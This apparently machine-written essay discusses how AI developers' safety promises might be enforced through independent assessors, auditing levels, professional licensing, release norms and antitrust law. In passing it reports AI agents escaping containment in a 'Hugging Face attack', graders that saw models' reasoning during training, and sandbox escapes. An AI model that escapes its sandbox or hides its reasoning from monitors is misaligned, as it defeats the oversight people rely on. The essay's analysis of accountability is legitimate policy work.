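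Outsiders could hardly have established this themselves. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's released models can still argue that progress has not sped up, apart from one jump, but the unreleased models make that argument untenable. In an accompanying study, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

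But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would show others how to go faster. He may be right, and METR was allowed to disclose that its findings depended on redacted material. Still, a reader who doubts METR has no way to find out whether its findings are sound.

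### Four levels of assurance

The value of a clean report depends on what the assessor could have found. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, and many co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this explicit. The first level consists of short audits of particular systems and is close to the best outside testing that developers already allow. The fourth is continuous verification, which is meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor and to be strong enough to support an international treaty.

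Applied to the kinds of promise that AI developers make, the levels would work roughly as follows.

| Level | How the auditor works | A breach the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests particular systems for a limited time and takes much of the company's account on trust | A model has a dangerous ability that the company said it lacked | A grader that saw the model's reasoning during training |
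| 2 | Sees more confidential material and examines the company's practices too | Staff cut three weeks of tests to four days | Records that somebody altered or left out |
| 3 | Relies much less on the company's word and compares independent sources | One team falsified its test log | A deception that many departments helped to organise |
| 4 | Verifies continuously and assumes that the company may be lying | The company hid an entire training run | Whether tests that everyone can see were "adequate" |

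The limit in the last cell applies to auditing in general, so developers that want auditors to clear them have to write promises auditors can check.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They think the higher levels need technical work before anyone can apply them. METR's October review, based on one document, would hardly exceed the first level. METR's team inside Anthropic might reach or come close to the second. OpenAI's assessors have some unusually deep access, including to unfinished models and training data, but only for questions OpenAI has agreed to.

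### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An auditor with excellent access may still go easy on the company that hired it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment that tested how much this matters, using 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The state required these plants to have private auditors measure their pollution. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee.

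The researchers randomly selected about half the plants for a different auditing system. They assigned each plant's auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. The researchers' own measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many auditors wrote down a number just below the limit. Out of every 100 plants, the auditors passed 93, and even if all 7 they reported were over the limit, so were 52 of those 93, or 56%. A clean audit was therefore almost useless as evidence, since it lowered the chance that a plant was breaking the law from 59% to 56% at best.

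Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The same audit firms reported more honestly under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement came from the terms of the job rather than from a better choice of auditor. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters cut the most.

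The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. The plants also had a reason to care about honest audits, because Gujarat's pollution regulator received the reports and could cut off a plant's electricity or shut it down. If nobody with such power had read the reports, honest audits might not have reduced pollution at all.

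### Who chooses and pays AI assessors

AI developers choose their own assessors, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. This can matter even if every assessor is honest. Suppose four organisations are qualified, and each independently has a 70% chance of judging a particular shortcut to be a breach. An assessor drawn at random would call it a breach 70% of the time. If the company can predict their views, it will find a lenient one unless all four would object, which happens only 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

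Money is a smaller problem for some assessors than it was in Gujarat. METR has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could lose a developer's goodwill without running short of money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* states that the company offers outside testers payment or subsidised access, which some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. But a tester paid on these terms may still want to be hired again.

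Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This suggests Goodfire values its independence, but it also means Goodfire and the company it assesses have discussed a deal far larger than any audit fee. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work.

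For a nonprofit like METR, access is probably a stronger temptation than money. Its researchers want to study the most advanced models, and only a few companies have them. No law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to keep a particular assessor. OpenAI doesn't need to dismiss Apollo or Transluce, because it can decline to renew their engagements, which end after four months and six weeks respectively. An assessor that wants a second, broader engagement has a reason to be tactful in its first report. But METR published harsh criticism of Anthropic's August report five days after Anthropic announced the employee-like access, so the risk of losing that access did not keep it quiet. Earlier, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion.

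Developers could adopt parts of the Gujarat system without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign assessors, but only four or five organisations are qualified, and random assignment would sometimes send the wrong specialists. In the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, at least the same organisation examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so no company could gain by having a softer assessor than its rivals.

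Repeat measurements are harder to use in AI safety assessments. A second team in Gujarat could return to the same chimney with the same instrument, but two good assessors may read the same safety case and disagree. Some parts of an assessment are more like a pollution reading. For example, a second team could run OpenAI's automated detector on a random sample of training runs and compare its results with the first team's.

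### Proposals for government evaluators

A government evaluator would not need the company's invitation. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The draft had one Republican backer as of 4 December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Two competing proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would also create a federal regulator and have models evaluated, but none of the three is law.

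Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners, limit their questions or send them away. A regulator can also demand the documents behind a finding and use them in a formal case, so government officials stationed inside an AI company could make it possible to prove a breach as well as observe it.

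Official status doesn't guarantee independence, though, because examiners who spend years in a company's offices can come to see its problems as the company does. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs, concluded that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She said that her superiors pressed her to change the finding and dismissed her in 2012 when she refused. The New York Fed denied that this was the reason, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. But in 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts from her secret recordings, in which colleagues sounded reluctant to confront the bank.

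A government evaluator of AI companies would also struggle to recruit. Few people can tell a serious safety test from a perfunctory one, and the developers pay them far more than a government agency normally could. INPO solved this problem for nuclear plants by matching the industry's salaries and borrowing staff from its members. But borrowing staff from OpenAI to inspect Anthropic would raise the same worries about trade secrets that made the 2026 negotiations so difficult.

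## Whether findings from other professions apply to AI developers

Nuclear companies could lend INPO their staff partly because few of them competed for the same customers. AI developers compete directly, and they differ from nuclear companies, law firms and hospitals in other ways that affect whether colleagues can punish a breach. The table shows how far AI developers met, at the end of 2026, eight conditions that helped informal punishment work elsewhere.

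| Condition | AI developers at the end of 2026 | Effect on informal enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| A small group that meets repeatedly | A handful of leading companies, but thousands of staff | Favours it among specialists, hinders it across the field |
| Agreement on good practice | Wide support for testing models before release, little agreement on how much testing is enough | Hinders it for contextual breaches |
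| Control over entry | No licence, examination or compulsory membership | Hinders it |
| Independence from the employer | Pay, shares and access to the best models all come from the employer | Hinders it |
| Conduct that peers can see | Teammates see a great deal, and rivals see mostly finished models | Favours it within a team, hinders it between companies |
| Responsibility traceable to a person | Many people contribute to each model and each test | Hinders it |
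| Costly exclusion | An engineer whom one company avoids can usually work for another | Hinders it |
| An outside authority in reserve | California can sue a company, but nobody can suspend an engineer's right to work | Favours it slightly |

Jasmine Wang's guess at the share of staff who signed the July letter implies that leading developers employ about 14,000 to 17,000 people. Oregon had slightly fewer lawyers than that in 2002, when its state bar feared that the profession was becoming too large for informal punishment to work. But people who specialise in one kind of safety work, such as monitoring models' reasoning, form a much smaller group and often move between the same few companies.

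Some of the conditions matter more than others. Shasta County's ranchers had no control over who moved in, yet gossip usually kept order among them because everyone could tell whose cow had strayed. Large-firm litigators needed a licence and answered to a judge, but neither requirement did much to prevent discovery abuse. AI developers' staff are more like the litigators, since they see little of what rivals do and depend on an employer that may gain from a shortcut.

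Scientific fields can punish members severely by excluding them. In a 2022 Stanford HAI interview, the philosopher Rob Reich recalled that biomedical researchers had adopted a moratorium on using CRISPR to edit human eggs, sperm and embryos. When a researcher edited embryos anyway, scientific meetings disinvited him, no journal would publish his articles, and China eventually imprisoned him. Reich said that almost nobody could name an AI scientist whom the field had cast out over a model. It still seems hard to name anyone cast out for breaking a safety commitment. But the gene-editing case was easier to punish than most breaches by AI developers, because the researcher broke a rule his field had already set.

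The promise not to train on a model's chain of thought meets some of the eight conditions. Few specialists care about it, and they broadly agree that such training is risky, though they disagree about whether to make an exception for process supervision. California could sue over a false statement about it. Colleagues can see a breach if they look for one, but outsiders can't. The other conditions are not met. Nobody needs a licence to build a grader, a leak that several teams overlooked is hard to blame on one person, and no one seems to have lost work or standing over the leaks. Korbak and Balesni, who had worked to keep models' reasoning readable, depended on OpenAI for their jobs and lost them. Specialists can therefore press their own employer to look for leaks, at some risk to themselves, but they have little influence over a rival.

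### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had chosen principles similar to those of medical ethics, such as preventing harm. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that these principles would probably achieve less in AI than in medicine, because AI development lacked medicine's common aims, long professional history, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and ways to hold people accountable.

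Doctors and patients want broadly the same thing, and doctors have a legal duty to serve the patient's interests. Mittelstadt contrasted this with AI companies, whose staff owe their main duty to shareholders. That is still true, and since Anthropic's stock market listing, it must satisfy public shareholders too. However, people at rival companies now share a fear of losing control of their models. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Dario Amodei's call for slower development on the day he published it. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. But Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the charter has no measurable criteria for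 when this applies. Employees who share the fear of losing control still have no professional duty to cite when a manager brings a launch date forward.

Medicine often revised its standards after a scandal. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and American rules of the 1970s followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI had had no comparable scandal when Mittelstadt wrote. The Hugging Face attack, in which Holland & Knight count about 1,200 escaped agents, may prompt a similar revision. But *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that each generation of models released without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. Since the attack apparently injured nobody, people may remember it as evidence that the industry can cope.

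Developers have better methods for putting principles into practice than they did in 2019. A frontier safety policy turns "prevent harm" into a list of capabilities, tests and safeguards, the kind of translation Mittelstadt found missing. These methods remain unproven, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report suggests. A written policy may also change little by itself. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on software engineers' decisions. He also cites a meta-analysis which found that codes reduced unethical behaviour only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

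Accountability has changed most, but only for companies. California can now penalise a developer for ignoring its own framework, and Illinois will require audits. Engineers are in the same position as in 2019. A professional body can expel them, but they can keep working because they need no licence. Mittelstadt also observed that developers may never learn how their decisions affected people, and cited research linking distance from victims to unethical conduct. If that is right, conscience may be a weaker check on AI developers than on clinicians, who see their patients.

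Comparing AI development with medicine probably makes medicine look better at policing itself than it is. A third of the American doctors who knew of an impaired or incompetent colleague had not reported the most recent case. An AI profession with every feature that Mittelstadt says medicine has and AI development lacks would still miss many breaches.

### How researchers changed their norms for releasing models

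AI researchers have already tried to change one of their own norms, which at the time was to publish code and models along with papers. Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, traces the attempt through 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but withheld the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to spread disinformation. It released them in stages until November.

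Other groups could build a similar model with $25,000 to $50,000 of computing power, so the delay depended on their restraint. Shevlane calls the result a partial success. A malicious person could have downloaded an equivalent model after about four to seven months.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, believed he had reproduced the largest version of GPT-2 and planned to publish it. OpenAI's head of policy called him and explained how people might misuse the model, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm but that the field needed a habit of caution before it built something dangerous. Leahy immediately decided not to publish, because he did not want to become the "famous case" of the first person to break the norm. He is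 only one person, but he gave up a good deal of attention to support a norm that nobody could have forced him to follow.

But two graduate students at Brown University published a copy in August, and a team at the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. Google's cloud computing service had given Leahy about $43,000 worth of computing power and the Brown students about $500,000 worth, apparently to advertise its chips. A few months later, Google's own researchers withheld a chatbot model while they weighed its risks. One part of a company can therefore follow a norm while another part helps people break it.

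Companies followed OpenAI's lead more often than universities did. AI21, an Israeli company, thought the danger was exaggerated but kept to OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the chipmaker NVIDIA had withheld its model to avoid bad publicity. Companies can also block their researchers from publishing, while university departments have little power to stop theirs. Shevlane notes that this power can be dangerous. In 2020, Google's reviewers asked Timnit Gebru to hold back a paper on the risks of large language models, and she left the company over the dispute.

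Shevlane's interviewees were probably more interested in the subject than most researchers, since most of those he emailed never replied. The norm in this case was also unusually easy to police, because anyone can see whether a group has published a model, so the case is better evidence about promises to publish or withhold something than about promises on training methods.

Since then, the leading companies have largely abandoned the expectation of openness. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an online service, which let it charge customers and cut off those who misused the model. Companies still stage releases mainly where doing so also protects their business. Meta, DeepSeek and, in 2025, OpenAI have published the weights of models far more capable than GPT-2. Delaying a release has become more respectable, though. Leahy wanted researchers to be able to take their time over a risky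 model without ridicule, and when OpenAI and Anthropic delayed models in 2026, sceptics tended to question whether the delays were genuine.

Shevlane suggested that AI research might be easier to govern if companies organised it around products and kept their methods secret, as drug companies do. The leading developers have moved a long way in that direction. They now have more control over who gets a dangerous model, and the high cost of training means that fewer groups have to agree. But secrecy prevents peers from seeing how a company trains and tests its models, which makes other promises harder to enforce.

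### Licensing AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, proposed that AI engineers, like doctors, should need a licence that they can lose. Sharma's longer paper, *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, explains how this would work. A federal board would license anyone who builds commercial AI products. Degree courses would have to cover safety and ethics, and the profession would write detailed technical standards. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to a disciplinary tribunal, which could order training, impose a fine or revoke the licence. People harmed by bad engineering could also sue for malpractice, and Sharma expects employers to pay for insurance against these claims.

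The tribunal would not have to follow the constitutional limits on who can sue in federal court, so it could hear a complaint about skipped tests before anyone was hurt. Standards could also require engineers to record their decisions, as doctors record consultations, which would make some breaches easier to prove.

Sharma would have the profession and a board that includes lay members define malpractice, and a separate agency enforce the standards in case engineers protect one another. The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that AI engineers agree on enough for courts to hold them to a professional standard. Sharma replies that licensing would force the field to mature, and that a profession can begin by prohibiting its worst practices. Such prohibitions might work for a falsified test log. They would help less with tests that are merely too short, because courts in malpractice cases compare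 an engineer with the rest of the profession. If every developer has cut its tests from three weeks to four days, an engineer who does the same has met the customary standard.

The proposed licence also has gaps where safety commitments matter most. Sharma would exempt engineers in research labs and let the board decide whether testing a model counts as AI engineering. According to Holland & Knight, an internal research model ran about 95% of the agents that escaped before the Hugging Face attack. Under Sharma's proposal, the people in charge of that test might not have needed a licence.

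A company could also move its work to a country that requires no licence. Congress could reduce the incentive to move by requiring a licensed engineer to sign for every model sold in the United States, wherever the company built it. Few developers would give up American customers to avoid this. The rule would not cover models that a company uses only internally abroad, and it leaves open what a signature would mean. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (O'Keefe, 2021) quotes the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, which forbids engineers to sign plans that others prepared without their direction and control. Hardly anyone could honestly sign for an entire frontier model under that standard.

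AI-written code makes it harder to apply findings from other professions to AI developers. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) points out that licensing has no terms for what a credential certifies when its holder did not produce the substance of the work. It suggests certifying particular ways of working with AI, or making whoever signs off on the work strictly liable for the result.

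The hardest objection is that companies make the promises and executives set the deadlines, but the penalty would fall on engineers. Sharma answers that hospital administrators control the budget but cannot make doctors commit malpractice. An engineer with a licence to lose has a reason for refusing that managers must take seriously. How well this works depends on how easily a company can find another engineer who will agree. Suppose it needs one of ten qualified engineers to approve a shortened test, and each would independently agree 20% of the time. If it can ask all ten, its chance of getting approval is 89%. If fear for their licences cuts each engineer's chance of agreeing to 5%, the company's chance is still 40%. A duty to report every refusal to the board would make it much riskier for the company to ask one engineer after another.

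Mittelstadt also suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, but warned that focusing on unethical individuals diverts attention from the companies that employ them. Licensing seems most useful when a company can break a promise only with a particular person's signature, and it would do little if executives rewrote the promise. Sharma also concedes that professionalisation could take years and that American medical boards lack the resources to enforce their standards properly.

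### AI assurance as a profession

Assessors may be easier to organise into a profession than engineers, because there are fewer of them and their job is to give an opinion under their own name. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on interviews with 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance, the work of checking whether AI systems and their makers deserve trust. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how to apply these skills and who should certify assessors.

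Some interviewees wanted technical standards to make assessments more consistent, while others found that standards often narrowed what an assessor could examine. Groves and colleagues concluded that certification was no "silver bullet" and recommended separate tracks for different specialisms. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but the organisations that assess frontier developers have the same disagreements, and they share no test for whether a safety case is good enough.

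The interviewees expected regulation and market demand to drive the creation of a profession. Illinois's audit requirement could supply some of that demand from 2028. If the law accepted only certified assessors, losing the certificate would end an assessor's business, a much heavier penalty than any AI engineers now face from their peers. But a certificate would not stop an assessor from being lenient with the company that pays it, as many auditors in Gujarat were.

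### What competition law allows

Even if developers agreed on what counts as a breach, American competition law would limit how they could jointly punish it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal "per se", whatever the justification.

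Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers once had an ethical rule against competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would tempt engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), holding that exceptions to the Sherman Act for dangerous goods and services "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not defend their rule by arguing that competition was dangerous.

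The diamond dealers' most powerful sanction is exclusion by the whole trade, which is also the riskiest of their sanctions for AI developers to copy. If five developers agree to cut off a sixth for breaking its safety policy, a court may rule the agreement illegal without considering whether the sixth deserved it. A developer can still decide on its own to stop sharing research with that rival, and an engineer can decide not to work there.

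O'Keefe sees a narrow way for a professional body's ethical code to forbid members to build unsafe AI without breaching antitrust law. A court might apply the rule of reason if the code did not directly affect prices or output and corrected a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge whether a model is safe, though O'Keefe does not claim that the code would survive. The benefits would also have to reach customers, so protecting the general public would not count, although the public bears much of the danger. In the nearest medical precedent, an appeals court held in 1983 that the rule of reason applied to the American Medical Association's ban on associating with chiropractors, but the association eventually lost the case.

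An agreed pause raises the same antitrust problem. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a company that pauses alone runs little legal risk, because it has made no agreement, but achieves little. A formal agreement to pause together looks like an agreement to limit output. Separate contracts between each company and an auditor that tests models and triggers pauses would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still halt another's work. A pause works better if the companies commit to it, verify it and penalise defectors, but those features are also evidence of an agreement. A company that lost in court could owe three times the damage it caused.

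Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the division's current head, Stanley Woodward, considers the existing law sufficient and has offered to meet any developer with a concern. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. That statement would probably cover a warning about a new way for models to escape a sandbox, but it does not settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still inviting arguments on both sides in *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

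Regulators have reasons to be wary of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while lobbying for regulations that could keep out new competitors, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A shared standard can also discourage companies from doing better than it requires. According to Clubic, European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

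Congress could remove the obstacle by requiring every developer to stop at a defined threshold, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead thought this was the cleanest solution but saw no sign in June that it would happen soon. By early December, Congress had not passed any of the main bills on frontier AI.
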